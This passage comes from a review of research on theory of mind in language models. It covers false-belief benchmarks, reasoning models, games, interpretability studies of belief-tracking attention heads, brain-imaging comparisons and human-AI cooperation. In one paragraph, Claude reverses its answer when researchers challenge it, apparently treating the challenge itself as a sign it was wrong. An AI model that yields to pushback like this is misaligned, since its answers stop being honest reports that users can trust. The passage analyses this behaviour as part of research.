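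Here g(s) is the proportion of questions about story s that the model gets right. The second term, h(s), favours stories that can still reach the required number of people, rooms and important actions. The program tries 50 random continuations, and h(s) is 0.1 times the proportion that do not meet these requirements. If a model gets 40 per cent of the questions about an unfinished story right, and half of the continuations do not meet the requirements, then f = 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. A story on which the model scores 70 per cent has a value of at least 0.7, so the program would develop the first story, which has the lower value.

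Sclar and colleagues tested models on 18 sets of stories, each using a different combination of actions. GPT-4o averaged 38 per cent accuracy across the sets and scored 9 per cent on its worst, while Llama-3.1-70B averaged 30 per cent and scored 0 per cent on its worst. On a random sample of 1,000 questions that also covered beliefs about other people's beliefs, which the search had not targeted, GPT-4o scored 61 per cent and Llama 57 per cent.

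Even these averages do not show how well the models would do on ordinary stories, because the program selected stories for their difficulty. Some of that difficulty is specific to the model the stories were chosen to challenge. GPT-4o scored 61 per cent on stories selected to be hard for it, 68 per cent on those selected for Llama, and 74 per cent on those selected for a third model, Mixtral.

For about half of the questions, the right answer depends on whose belief the question is about. For the rest, every character would give the same answer, so keeping track of events is enough. GPT-4o got 58 per cent of the first kind right but only 37 per cent of the second, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Sclar and colleagues conclude that language models are poor at keeping track of events, which they need to do before they can track beliefs. Another possible explanation is that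 the models answered as if a character were mistaken even when none was.

Random stories would have missed much of this. When Sclar and colleagues generated stories at random from the three actions used in an older benchmark, at least 78 per cent contained no question on which the characters' beliefs differed. But a high score on ExploreToM would not prove that a model tracks beliefs, because ExploreToM failed the audit by Zhong and colleagues.

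### Reasoning models and new altered stories

The models in these studies mostly answered straight away, but developers now also train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. De Haan and colleagues tested four of them: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. They also tested Claude with its reasoning turned off. On ordinary Sally-Anne stories, all of them got full marks, except that Grok-3-mini scored 0.67 on questions about what one character thinks another believes.

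The researchers then wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case the models had trained on the originals. In one, a shoe enthusiast called Jake finds a see-through box that contains children's toys but is labelled "nike shoes". Each story had two questions. A correct answer with sound reasoning earned 1 point. A nearly correct answer, or a mistake that the model later corrected, earned half a point. The table gives the average score for each story.

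| Change to the story | Claude, reasoning | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Character can't read | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Trusted friend explains | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Character wrote the label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Object moves between transparent containers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
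| Object is on the containers, not in them | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Phone call explains the move | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Reasoning models answer correctly after most of the changes that made GPT-3.5 fail. But there is only one story for each change, so small differences between the models mean little.

In the two stories that almost every model failed, someone moves a flower while Adu is at school. In one, the flower goes from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, and in the other, from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are hard because the reader has to picture the room, which comes naturally to people but not to language models.

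The wording of the stories could explain the zeros more simply. Both stories say that Adu enters the room and doesn't know what happened while he was away, but neither says that he looks around. Ullman's story about the cat on the basket does say that John looked around the room. Without that detail, a reader tracking Adu's beliefs could reasonably answer that he would go to the chest, where he had left the flower. The zeros are therefore poor evidence that the models can't work out what a person sees.

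GPT-5's only other score of zero was on a question about which way a driver who can't read will turn when he reaches a road sign. The story doesn't give enough information to know.

### Games and plans instead of stories

Another way to keep a model from relying on familiar stories is to have it interact with another player. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this with two games, comparing 251 people with 2,099 runs of models from four families.

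In the first game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The person or model plays the employee for 150 rounds against a program that accounts for how its own choices influence the employee. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 earned much less. When those three models had to predict the employer's choice before making their own, GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, which did not differ significantly from people's.

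Gemini's payoff also rose, from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were significantly worse than chance. A model can therefore earn more without understanding its opponent any better, so Sohail and colleagues also fitted several formulas to the players' choices. In one, players learn only from past payoffs. In another, they predict the opponent from its past choices, and in a third they also account for how their own choices affect the opponent. The third fitted people's choices best. Comparing formulas reveals more than a score does, but the computation is still inferred from behaviour.

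The second game was rock-paper-scissors with the letters J, Q and Z in place of the usual names, because language models tend to favour some of the names over others. Each player played 40 rounds against each of three programs, which reasoned to different depths about their opponent. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the program it faced and did better than people. A player can't pass this test by remembering how the Sally-Anne story ends, but could do well just by detecting patterns in the moves.

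*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) also tests whether models can plan and act to make someone else believe something. The score differences it reports imply that GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of the false-belief tasks and people in 55 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 48 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 36 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, never succeeded. The leading models of 2025 would probably all do well on a standard Sally-Anne story, but their scores here differ greatly. Some of the difference may come from how well they plan rather than how well they understand beliefs.

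The newest models in all these comparisons date from 2025, so the scores may underestimate what the models of late 2026 can do.

### What longer reasoning shows

De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning makes models more reliable without giving them a new ability. They rely on a 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues, which found that training a model to reason helps it find answers it could already have reached without the training, given enough attempts. If the same is true of theory of mind, the models that failed in 2023 had the ability but used it unreliably.

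In one example, Claude answered without reasoning about a story in which Jake puts toys in a box, writes a misleading label and then reads it. Claude first said Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake had just put the toys there himself. But Claude seems to have taken the question as a sign that it was wrong, since it began by saying they were right to question its answer. When only two answers are likely, a model that switches answers whenever it is challenged will often end up with the right one. De Haan and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude without reasoning is not the same as the model before reasoning training.

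A model that has to write out the steps may still have the principle, just as someone who can multiply large numbers only on paper still knows how to multiply. If a model's written reasoning repeatedly applies the rule that people know what they can see, and the rule gives the right answer in unfamiliar stories, the model is in some sense using that rule. But the answer may not be based on the written steps, and the steps can also follow a template. When Claude reasoned about the flower on the chest, it called the story a "classic false belief task" and did not consider whether Adu could see the suitcase.

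To test whether reasoning helps a model track beliefs, researchers also need stories in which the character's belief is true. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from such stories, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded version of the ToMi stories. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models whose reasoning effort users can set.

| Model | Character is mistaken | Character is right | Average |
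|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

A model that always assumed the character was mistaken would score 100 per cent in the first column and 0 in the second. As o3-mini reasoned for longer, it moved towards this pattern and its average did not improve, so it became more likely to expect a false belief but no better at telling whether the character had one. More reasoning raised o1's score by 12 points on stories where the character was right and lowered it by only 1.5 points on the others, as would be expected if it were tracking beliefs better. If the test had included only false-belief stories, o3-mini would have appeared to improve by 37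 points and o1 to get slightly worse.

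## What happens inside a language model when it tracks a belief

A language model may answer a question about a false-belief story correctly by inferring what the character believes, by following a template from similar stories, or by using a general method, unrelated to minds, for handling out-of-date information. All three would give the same answer, but they should rely on different parts of the network. Parts that store a story template should affect the answer only in stories of that kind. Parts specialized for beliefs should affect it when a person is mistaken but not when a photograph is out of date, and parts that handle outdated information in general should affect it in both cases.

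Researchers can study how a language model tracks a belief if the model's weights are public, because they can record and change all of its internal activity. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and neurons, which process the information at each position. The model produces its answer from the activity at the last token.

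### Reading beliefs from a model's activity

The simplest method is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a particular fact from the model's internal activity. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the attention heads of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, as the models processed false-belief stories. Some heads carried information about what the main character believed, and some about what an all-knowing reader would believe. Probe accuracy varied between models and tasks, and was generally higher for the all-knowing reader's beliefs. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found a similar separation in the heads of models that process video.

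According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, later work found that these representations become more reliable in larger models and after instruction tuning (training to follow requests). The representation of the all-knowing reader's view is fairly stable, but the representation of a character's belief shifts with irrelevant changes in wording, just as the models' answers do.

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* gives an example, using texts which say that Anna believes a cup is blue and that the cup is really red. In a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a probe on the colour words could identify perfectly whether a colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. But the part of the activity at those words that controlled the model's answer did not distinguish between the two.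 When the researchers changed that part, answers about Anna's belief and about reality moved almost equally.

### Copying one head's output into another prompt

Researchers use activation patching to find where a model processes information that influences its output (*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, 2026). They run the model on two matched prompts, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

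Sahin and colleagues used patching to find out how the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solves false-belief tasks. The model has 1,920 attention heads, 40 in each of its 48 layers. They compared beliefs with a photograph and a copy of a Python list, which can also go out of date.

| Case | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. She will go to Elm Avenue. | Alice watches Bob move the truck, then drives away. She will go to Juniper Lane. |
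| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue. Bob then moves it. The picture shows Elm Avenue. | Bob moves the truck before the photographer takes the picture. It shows Juniper Lane. |
| Python list | `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list. An item in `a` then changes from R to S. The item in `b` is still R. | `b = a` makes `b` a second name (an alias) for the same list. The item in `b` is now S. |

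The other two story templates involve a woman who dyes her hair and a book that a librarian moves to another section.

To find heads that register whether a belief is out of date, the researchers needed pairs of stories with the same answer. For example, in a false-belief story, Bob moves the truck from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane after Alice has left, so she will go to Elm Avenue. In the matched true-belief story, Alice watches him move it from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, so she will also go to Elm Avenue. The researchers copied one head's output at the last token from the false-belief story into the true-belief story. If the head carries the location, the model's answer should not change, because both answers are Elm Avenue. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the answer should shift towards Juniper Lane, which is the truck's old location in the true-belief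 story and the wrong answer to both stories.

To find attention heads that carry the answer, researchers paired two false-belief stories with the streets swapped. Alice is mistaken in both stories, so only a head that carries location information should change the answer. The researchers also used pairs that differed in both the streets and whether Alice was mistaken.

The score for each head is

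s = (L′_alt − L′_orig) − (L_alt − L_orig)

L is a logit, the number a model assigns to a possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. L_orig is the logit of the prompt's correct answer, L_alt is the logit of the answer the patch should make more likely, and the primes mark the values after patching. If Elm Avenue's logit is six higher than Juniper Lane's before the patch and two higher afterwards, the score is −2 − (−6) = 4. Each one-point change in the difference between the logits changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 2.7, so a head can have a large effect without changing which answer is more likely.

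### One set of heads for detecting, another for fetching

The heads that registered an out-of-date belief were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that carried the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Across all 1,920 heads, the scores for the two kinds of pair had a correlation of only 0.21, so the two roles mostly involved different heads.

The sum of the two lists correlated at 0.98 with the scores for pairs that differed in both respects, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. When the researchers shuffled the heads within each layer, the correlation never rose above about 0.45, so the match depends on individual heads and not just on which layers are active. The addition isn't exact, since the best fit gave the answer heads about 0.8 of their separate effect. Gemma-2-27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, showed the same order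 of layers, and the sum correlated at 0.99.

The researchers then compared the scores across the three tasks.

| Tasks compared | Heads that register divergence | Heads that carry the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The pattern for an out-of-date belief resembled the pattern for a copied list even more than it resembled the pattern for a photograph. A memorized Sally-Anne story would not easily explain this, because the list-copying programs have no characters, rooms or events. The attention heads that carry the answer also don't seem specific to reasoning about minds, since their scores had a correlation of 0.91 with their scores on a control story that only asked where something was.

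Sahin and colleagues tested whether the heads carry the same signal in each task, since similar scores don't prove that they do. They took 22 of the belief-divergence heads and measured how their average output differed between out-of-date and up-to-date cases, separately for beliefs, photographs and code. They then added each difference to the heads' output while the model answered belief questions. Relative to a random change of the same size, the signal from beliefs moved the model 20.9 logits towards the alternative answer, the one from photographs 23.2 and the one from code 15.6. Mixing up which head received which signal reduced the effect to within one logit of zero.

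The photograph signal did as well as the belief signal on the belief prompts, even though the researchers had calculated the belief signal from those same prompts, which should have given it an advantage. The signals transferred less well in other directions. On photograph questions, the belief signal had 68 per cent of the effect of the photograph signal, and the code signal had 23 per cent. On code questions, the belief signal had 36 per cent of the effect of the code signal, and the photograph signal had 39 per cent. The tasks therefore share part of a signal, and each may also have a part of its own.

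### How the signal changes the answer

The later heads seem to use the divergence signal to select which part of the text to attend to. Before any intervention, 26 of these heads attended more to the truck's old location when Alice was mistaken and to its current location when she was not. The researchers measured the average difference between the model's activations on false-belief and true-belief prompts, just before these heads. Subtracting four times this difference on false-belief prompts shifted the heads' attention towards the current location, and adding the same amount on true-belief prompts shifted it towards the old one.

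The effect on the model's answers was weaker. Adding the difference to true-belief prompts reduced accuracy from 92.9 to 64.4 per cent, while a random change of the same size reduced it only to 85.8. On false-belief prompts, subtracting the difference weakened the model's preference for the right answer by an average of 13.5 logits, but accuracy fell only from 96.9 to 94.2 per cent, about the same as with a random change (94.7). The model's initial preference was evidently so strong that even a shift of this size rarely changed its answer.

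The redirected attention also accounted for only part of the shift. Each head has a query, a set of numbers that determines which parts of the text it draws on. Restoring the heads' original queries undid 21 per cent of the shift on false-belief prompts and 58 per cent on true-belief prompts. Restoring the queries of other heads in the same layers undid 5 and 7 per cent, respectively. The signal must therefore reach the answer by other routes as well.

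### Out of date, or just mentioned first?

The stories have a flaw that could have produced much of this pattern. The answer is always the first location in the text when Alice is mistaken and the second when she is right. A head that seems to register a false belief could instead be causing the rest of the model to use the first location mentioned.

The researchers could separate these explanations using Python code, because they could move the relevant item without changing whether the list was a copy. Across 144 short programs, they measured how similar the heads' outputs were for each pair of programs. For the divergence heads they had found with code, the pattern of similarities correlated at 0.85 with whether the list was a copy or an alias, and at most 0.21 with measures of the item's position. But in another set of programs, the item's position fitted the pattern better (0.41) than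 the copy-or-alias distinction did (0.29).

A further patching experiment used pairs of programs with the same correct answer at the same position in the text. Patching the divergence heads still changed the model's preference, by 89 to 99 per cent as much as it did without this matching. So these heads do more than point to a position in the code. No equivalent control exists for the stories, although many of the same heads are involved.

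The programs also suggest that the heads register whether a record is separate more than whether it is wrong. If a program copies a list and then changes its first item, the copy and the original still have the same second item. Yet the heads' outputs differed between a copy and an alias even when the question was about an unchanged item. If beliefs work the same way, the model treats someone who has left the room as having a separate view, even of things that nobody has touched.

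### Keeping track of whose belief it is

A divergence signal alone isn't enough for a story with several characters, because the model must also identify whose belief the question is about. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama-3-70B in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They describe a mechanism in which the model attaches the same internal label to a piece of information and to the later point in the text where it will need that information. Attention heads then match the two labels and retrieve the information.

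*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model links Bob, jar and beer, and separately Carla, cup and coffee. A question about Bob and the jar then leads it to beer. Another signal represents whether one character can see what another does, and controls whether a change enters the first character's belief. Sahin and colleagues suggest that their divergence signal may select either the old or the current information, and that a lookback of this kind then fetches the selected information.

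The study of Anna and the cup, by the same three researchers, also found that one part of the model's activity holds the colour, whether believed or real, and another part, at the end of the question, selects which of the two colours to report. The researchers tested the second part by copying it from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour. In every case, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it had, not the colour from the other text. The copied part therefore carried an instruction to report the belief, not the belief's content. In OLMo-2-7B, removing this part reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

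In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele and colleagues then asked whether this selection is specific to beliefs. They trained a method to find the activity that controls a model's answers about a hypothetical situation, such as the colour a flower would have if things were different. Changing the same activity also controlled answers about what someone believed, what colour the flower had been yesterday and what colour it had in a painting. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random change and 1 is full control, this transfer averaged between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models with about three billion parameters each. Beliefs did not stand out from the other cases. Steele and colleagues reached much the same conclusion as the study of photographs and code, using different texts and methods.

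### Beliefs and photographs in the human brain

The photograph comparison comes from a 1990 study of preschoolers, in which Deborah Zaitchik compared false beliefs with "false" photographs. Brain researchers later adopted it. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep an outdated record separate from the facts, but only the belief stories are about a mind. Any part of the brain that responds more to the belief stories may therefore be specialized for thinking about minds.

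The main candidate in the brain is the temporo-parietal junction (TPJ), an area above and behind each ear. Brain-imaging studies such as *Re-imaging the intentional stance* and *Taking common ground into account* found that the TPJ on both sides of the brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. So do the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex, two areas near the midline. Many researchers think the right TPJ is particularly important for theory of mind.

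Critics doubt that the temporo-parietal junction (TPJ) is specialized for thinking about minds. A region very close to the right TPJ becomes active when an unexpected event draws a person's attention, and one study found that attention and thinking about minds seemed to share a single region. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, used higher-resolution scans and found two neighbouring regions instead. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta asked in the title of a 2011 paper whether the photograph comparison tests theory of mind or working memory. Schurz, Aichhorn and colleagues (2013), in *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, combined the results of many studies and found that part of the left TPJ is active both when people think about false beliefs and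 when they work out what someone else can see. They suggest that this part represents differences in perspective of any kind.

People and language models could each have both a special system for beliefs and a general one. The two lines of research look for different things, and each could miss one of these systems. Brain researchers subtract the response to photographs from the response to beliefs, which removes anything the two have in common and would hide a general divergence detector if people had one. Sahin and colleagues looked for heads with similar effects across tasks, which is a good way to find shared parts but not parts that serve only beliefs. They found 49 heads with statistically significant effects for out-of-date beliefs and 19 for out-of-date photographs. The significance thresholds differed, so this isn't evidence of a belief circuit, but it doesn't rule one out.

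The right TPJ and the model's divergence heads may carry different information. According to a 2022 study that Sahin and colleagues cite, activity in the right TPJ reflects which situation a person has in mind, but not whether that person is right. The divergence heads register whether a record may differ from reality without registering what it contains. This comparison doesn't settle much because a brain region and a set of attention heads are so different, and especially because brain scans show only where activity occurs, while patching changes it and measures the result.

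### Results that point to specialization

The findings of *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) seem to conflict with the idea of a general mechanism. The researchers gave six models, with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks grouped into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They identified the 0.1 per cent of neurons that mattered most for each task. Two tasks in the same group shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for two tasks from different groups. Computer code was in the formal group and belief attribution was in the social group, so according to this study, code and belief attribution rely on largely different neurons.

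The researchers also disrupted the important neurons for one task and measured the effect on others. Disrupting neurons for a social task reduced accuracy by 7.9 per cent on other social tasks and by 2.0 per cent on tasks from other groups. For formal reasoning, the reductions were 32.0 and 3.0 per cent. Judged by the size of the damage, social reasoning was the least clearly defined of the four groups.

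The two studies may both be right. Han and colleagues examined neurons, which process information at one position, while Sahin and colleagues examined attention heads, which move it between positions. A model could fetch information about people and programs with the same heads and process it with different neurons. The tasks also differed. Only two of the nine social tasks were about beliefs or goals, while others concerned emotions, relationships and social norms. The code tasks required the model to give the output of short programs and were not designed as counterparts to false beliefs. The obvious next step is to apply the neuron analysis to the matched beliefs, photographs and lists.

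Researchers have had mixed results when using the brain researchers' method to find belief units in language models. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) compared how units in 11 language models responded to ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories. They switched off the one per cent of units that responded most strongly to the belief stories. This did not damage performance on three theory-of-mind benchmarks significantly more than switching off random units. Switching off units they had found with arithmetic problems did more damage.

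We would expect this if the model used the same mechanism for beliefs and photographs, because comparing the two would cancel it out. But the method may simply be unreliable, since it used only ten stories of each kind and also worked badly for mathematics. In a similar experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues used 100 new stories for each condition and did reduce theory-of-mind scores more than a control did. The effect came mainly from units they had found with stories about false beliefs and economic games. Units found with stories about moral intentions or what speakers mean did not consistently reduce scores more than the controls did.

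Other work has also tied belief tracking to more general abilities. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) found that disturbing a tiny fraction of a model's parameters damaged its theory of mind, along with its ability to locate information in a text and understand language. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that investigates other models, reports "belief heads" in small models from two families. In one of these models, the heads formed during training at about the same time as the ability to answer questions about beliefs. This timing makes it more likely that the heads matter for that ability, but showing that they are specific to beliefs would require a comparison with photographs or code.

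### Is a general mechanism a theory of agents?

The divergence signal has much of what we would want from a principle. It is abstract, applies to very different material, affects the model's answers, and is useful for understanding people who are mistaken. The same heads also work on photographs and code, but that alone is not an objection. A program that multiplies by repeated addition still multiplies, even though no part of it does only that.

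Intuitive psychology, however, is about how agents act, which a photograph does not do. People expect Alice to go to Elm Avenue because she wants tacos and thinks the truck is there. In the experiments, what she wants never changes, so the model can get the answer by reporting the location in her outdated record, just as it does for the photograph. A story in which Alice wants to avoid the truck would be a better test. Her record would be the same, but she should now stay away from Elm Avenue. A model that only looks up records would still predict that she goes there.

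Finding the activity behind what a model reports doesn't necessarily reveal what it uses to draw conclusions, as an experiment by Steele and colleagues shows. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a coloured object and a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna while red and brown ones go to Ben. Changing one part of the model's activity always changed the colour it reported but never who it said would receive the object. Changing another part always changed who received the object but changed the reported colour only about a third of the time. The separation was less clean in a second model, and the task did not involve beliefs.

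The experiments also provide little evidence about how a model determines that a belief is out of date, the step that GPT-4 often missed in the stories about transparent containers. Researchers know more about how a model retrieves the answer afterwards. Sahin and colleagues patched heads only at the last token, by which point the model may already have determined whether Alice saw the truck move. Steele and colleagues showed that changing which of two people an observer saw painting a cup changed the model's answer in 99 per cent of cases, but they did not find the part of the model responsible.

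The evidence comes from a small range of models and stories. Sahin and colleagues studied two models, using three story templates and one code template, and ran the steering experiments only on Qwen. Each story has one relevant belief, one change and two possible answers. They did not test beliefs about other people's beliefs, characters who are misled after seeing the truth, or the varied stories of ExploreToM, where models make many more mistakes. The strongest models of late 2026 may work differently, and outside researchers can't examine their internal activity because the developers don't release the weights.

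None of these studies tests whether a model expects agents to act efficiently or infers what they want from the effort they make. Patching could test this too. A researcher could pair a story about a walker who goes round a wall with the same story without the wall, and look for heads that shift the model's prediction between the detour and the straight path. The control would need something that also takes an easy route but has no goals, such as a stream running round a rock. If the same heads mattered in both cases, the model would have learned something about paths but not necessarily about agents.

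## Why the difference matters when people and machines work together

Someone who shares a kitchen with a robot cares less about its internal workings than about whether it is useful and whether its behaviour makes sense. These are separate requirements. The robot has to predict what people will do in order to help them, and how they will interpret its actions in order to behave in a way they can follow.

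Suppose Ruth always keeps her medicine on a sunny windowsill, and a household robot moves the bottle to a cool cupboard while she is out. Fei and Zhao (2026) give a similar example in *Mental World Modeling* and warn that moving the bottle may be efficient but unsafe if the user doesn't know why it moved. To be useful, the robot should predict that Ruth will go to the windowsill at eight o'clock. A program could learn to predict this from a log of her mornings, without representing beliefs.

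To avoid alarming her, the robot must also predict how she will interpret the empty windowsill, or the sight of a robot carrying off her medicine. She will assume that the robot had a goal and look for one that explains its actions, and she may decide that it is throwing the medicine away. She reaches that conclusion through her intuitive psychology, so the robot needs a model of her assumptions to predict such conclusions in unfamiliar situations. It can still predict her movements without that model.

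Now suppose Ruth's daughter phones to say that the robot has put the medicine in the cupboard to keep it cool. Ruth will go to the cupboard and won't be alarmed. A program that relies on her routine will still predict that she goes to the windowsill, and one that relies on the rule that people get upset when their medicine disappears will still predict alarm. Both are wrong because they don't account for how the call changed her beliefs.

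Doering and colleagues argue that a model without beliefs and desires supports prediction but not interpretation or planning, because it cannot answer causal questions. Their claim is a little too strong, since a network could learn what people do after phone calls if it saw enough examples. But it might need new examples to learn what people do after reading a note on the fridge or hearing a remark from a neighbour, whereas a model that represents Ruth's belief only has to infer that the note or remark changes that belief.

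### Common ground or accuracy

Shu and colleagues give two reasons for building human assumptions into machines. The assumptions are a useful starting point, so a machine should need fewer examples to work out what people want and how much effort their actions take. They also serve as "common ground to promote mutual understanding". Shu and colleagues accept that a machine might find a good account of rewards that is nothing like a human one, but argue that it would still have to predict human intuitions to work with people successfully.

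Common ground also helps people correct a machine. If Ruth puts the bottle back on the windowsill while the robot watches, she expects it to infer that she wants the bottle there. If the robot inferred something else, she would have to guess how to show it what she wants.

Human-like assumptions are often wrong about people, which is the case against building them into machines. The gambling study showed that observers treat others as more rational than they are, and a machine that shares this assumption will make the same errors. A program that can predict from the time of day and the weather that Ruth will skip a dose may help her more than one that infers what she wants and believes.

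*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) treats the difference as an engineering choice for self-driving cars. A car can learn directly how human drivers act, or it can assume that they have aims and use that assumption to guide its learning. The paper compares the two methods both when the assumptions about drivers are right and when they are wrong, "as they inevitably will be in practice".

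A machine can use both an accurate model of what Ruth does and a separate model of how she interprets others. The difficulty comes when the machine acts on predictions she would not have made. For example, a car may be right to slow down because of a statistical pattern in another driver's steering, but its passengers will see no reason for the car to slow down.

### Cooking with a human partner

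Many experiments on cooperation use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish. Each soup earns 20 points. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) examines whether an agent plays better with people if it has practised with a model of human play.

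They had good reason to expect this. Programs had learned to beat experts at games such as Go by playing against themselves, but those games are competitive, so an opponent's mistake can only help. In one of their examples, a program chooses the move that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 when the person plays badly. In a cooperative version, the program chooses the move that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but both players get 1 when the person makes a mistake.

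Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained a small network on half of this data to copy the players' moves. The network had no planner and no built-in representation of goals. They then trained a second agent with this network as its partner. For comparison, they trained one agent with copies of itself and another with a varied population of agents.

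Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than the self-trained agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

The self-trained agents did not adapt to their human partners. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for the person to deliver its soup while that person was filling the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

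This supports the case for accuracy, since a crude copy of human moves was more useful than expecting an ideal partner. But the copy predicted people badly in the two kitchens where the agent had no advantage. In simulations, a planner that relied on the copy got stuck in loops when its partner was a slightly different model of human play. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen, so they did not test how the copied habits would work in a new one.

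The paper discusses another explanation, that practice with an erratic partner prepares an agent for more situations, whether or not the partner resembles a person. It considers this unlikely because the population-trained agent should have had the same benefit and still did badly, but it doesn't rule it out. People also did some of the adapting. The self-trained agents would deliver soup by only one route, and people learned to keep out of the way.

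Later studies gave agents a wider range of partners to practise with. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and gathers only tomatoes. An agent that had practised only with partners who played for points ignored this preference and added onions to the tomato soup, making the soup worthless. The paper proposes adding practice partners whose preferences don't lead to the highest score.

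*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent called CoMeDi with partners that follow different conventions, such as moving clockwise or anticlockwise. Twenty-five people played with it and three other agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi beat 3.25, the average score of people who played with an expert human partner, but the evidence for this advantage is thin (p = .045). The researchers also examined 5,000 moments from CoMeDi's games with people, and in 2,349 of them the play more likely than not followed one particular convention. CoMeDi may therefore have benefited as much from broad experience as from learning people's habits.

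None of these methods makes the agent easier for a person to understand. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) addresses this problem with a system that predicts the agent's next moves and shows them to the person as arrows on the screen. In a real kitchen, without a screen, people would have to infer the robot's intentions from how it moves.

### Working out what someone wants from words and actions

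An assistant can learn more about a person's aims by combining what they say with what they do. If someone asks for a red key when there are three, their route through a maze may show which one they mean. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that does this by inverse planning. It assumes that the person has worked out a plan for both of them and is saying part of it aloud. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to use those words if they had a particular plan.

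CLIPS doesn't have to settle on a single goal before it helps. It picks the action a with the lowest expected cost,

Σ P(g) × C(a, g)

where P(g) is the probability of goal g, and C(a, g) is the cost of reaching that goal if the assistant starts with a. Suppose someone asks for "the red door" to be unlocked when there are two. They want the blue gem with probability 0.6 and the green one with probability 0.4. Unlocking the left door puts the blue gem 5 steps away and the green one 20, for an expected cost of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11. Unlocking the right door puts both gems 7 steps away. CLIPS would unlock the right door, although the left one is better for the more likely goal.

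The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and 25 household tasks in a simulator. In one household task, a person sets out three plates and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out that the person wants three of each. The table shows the average probability that each assistant gave to the person's true goal.

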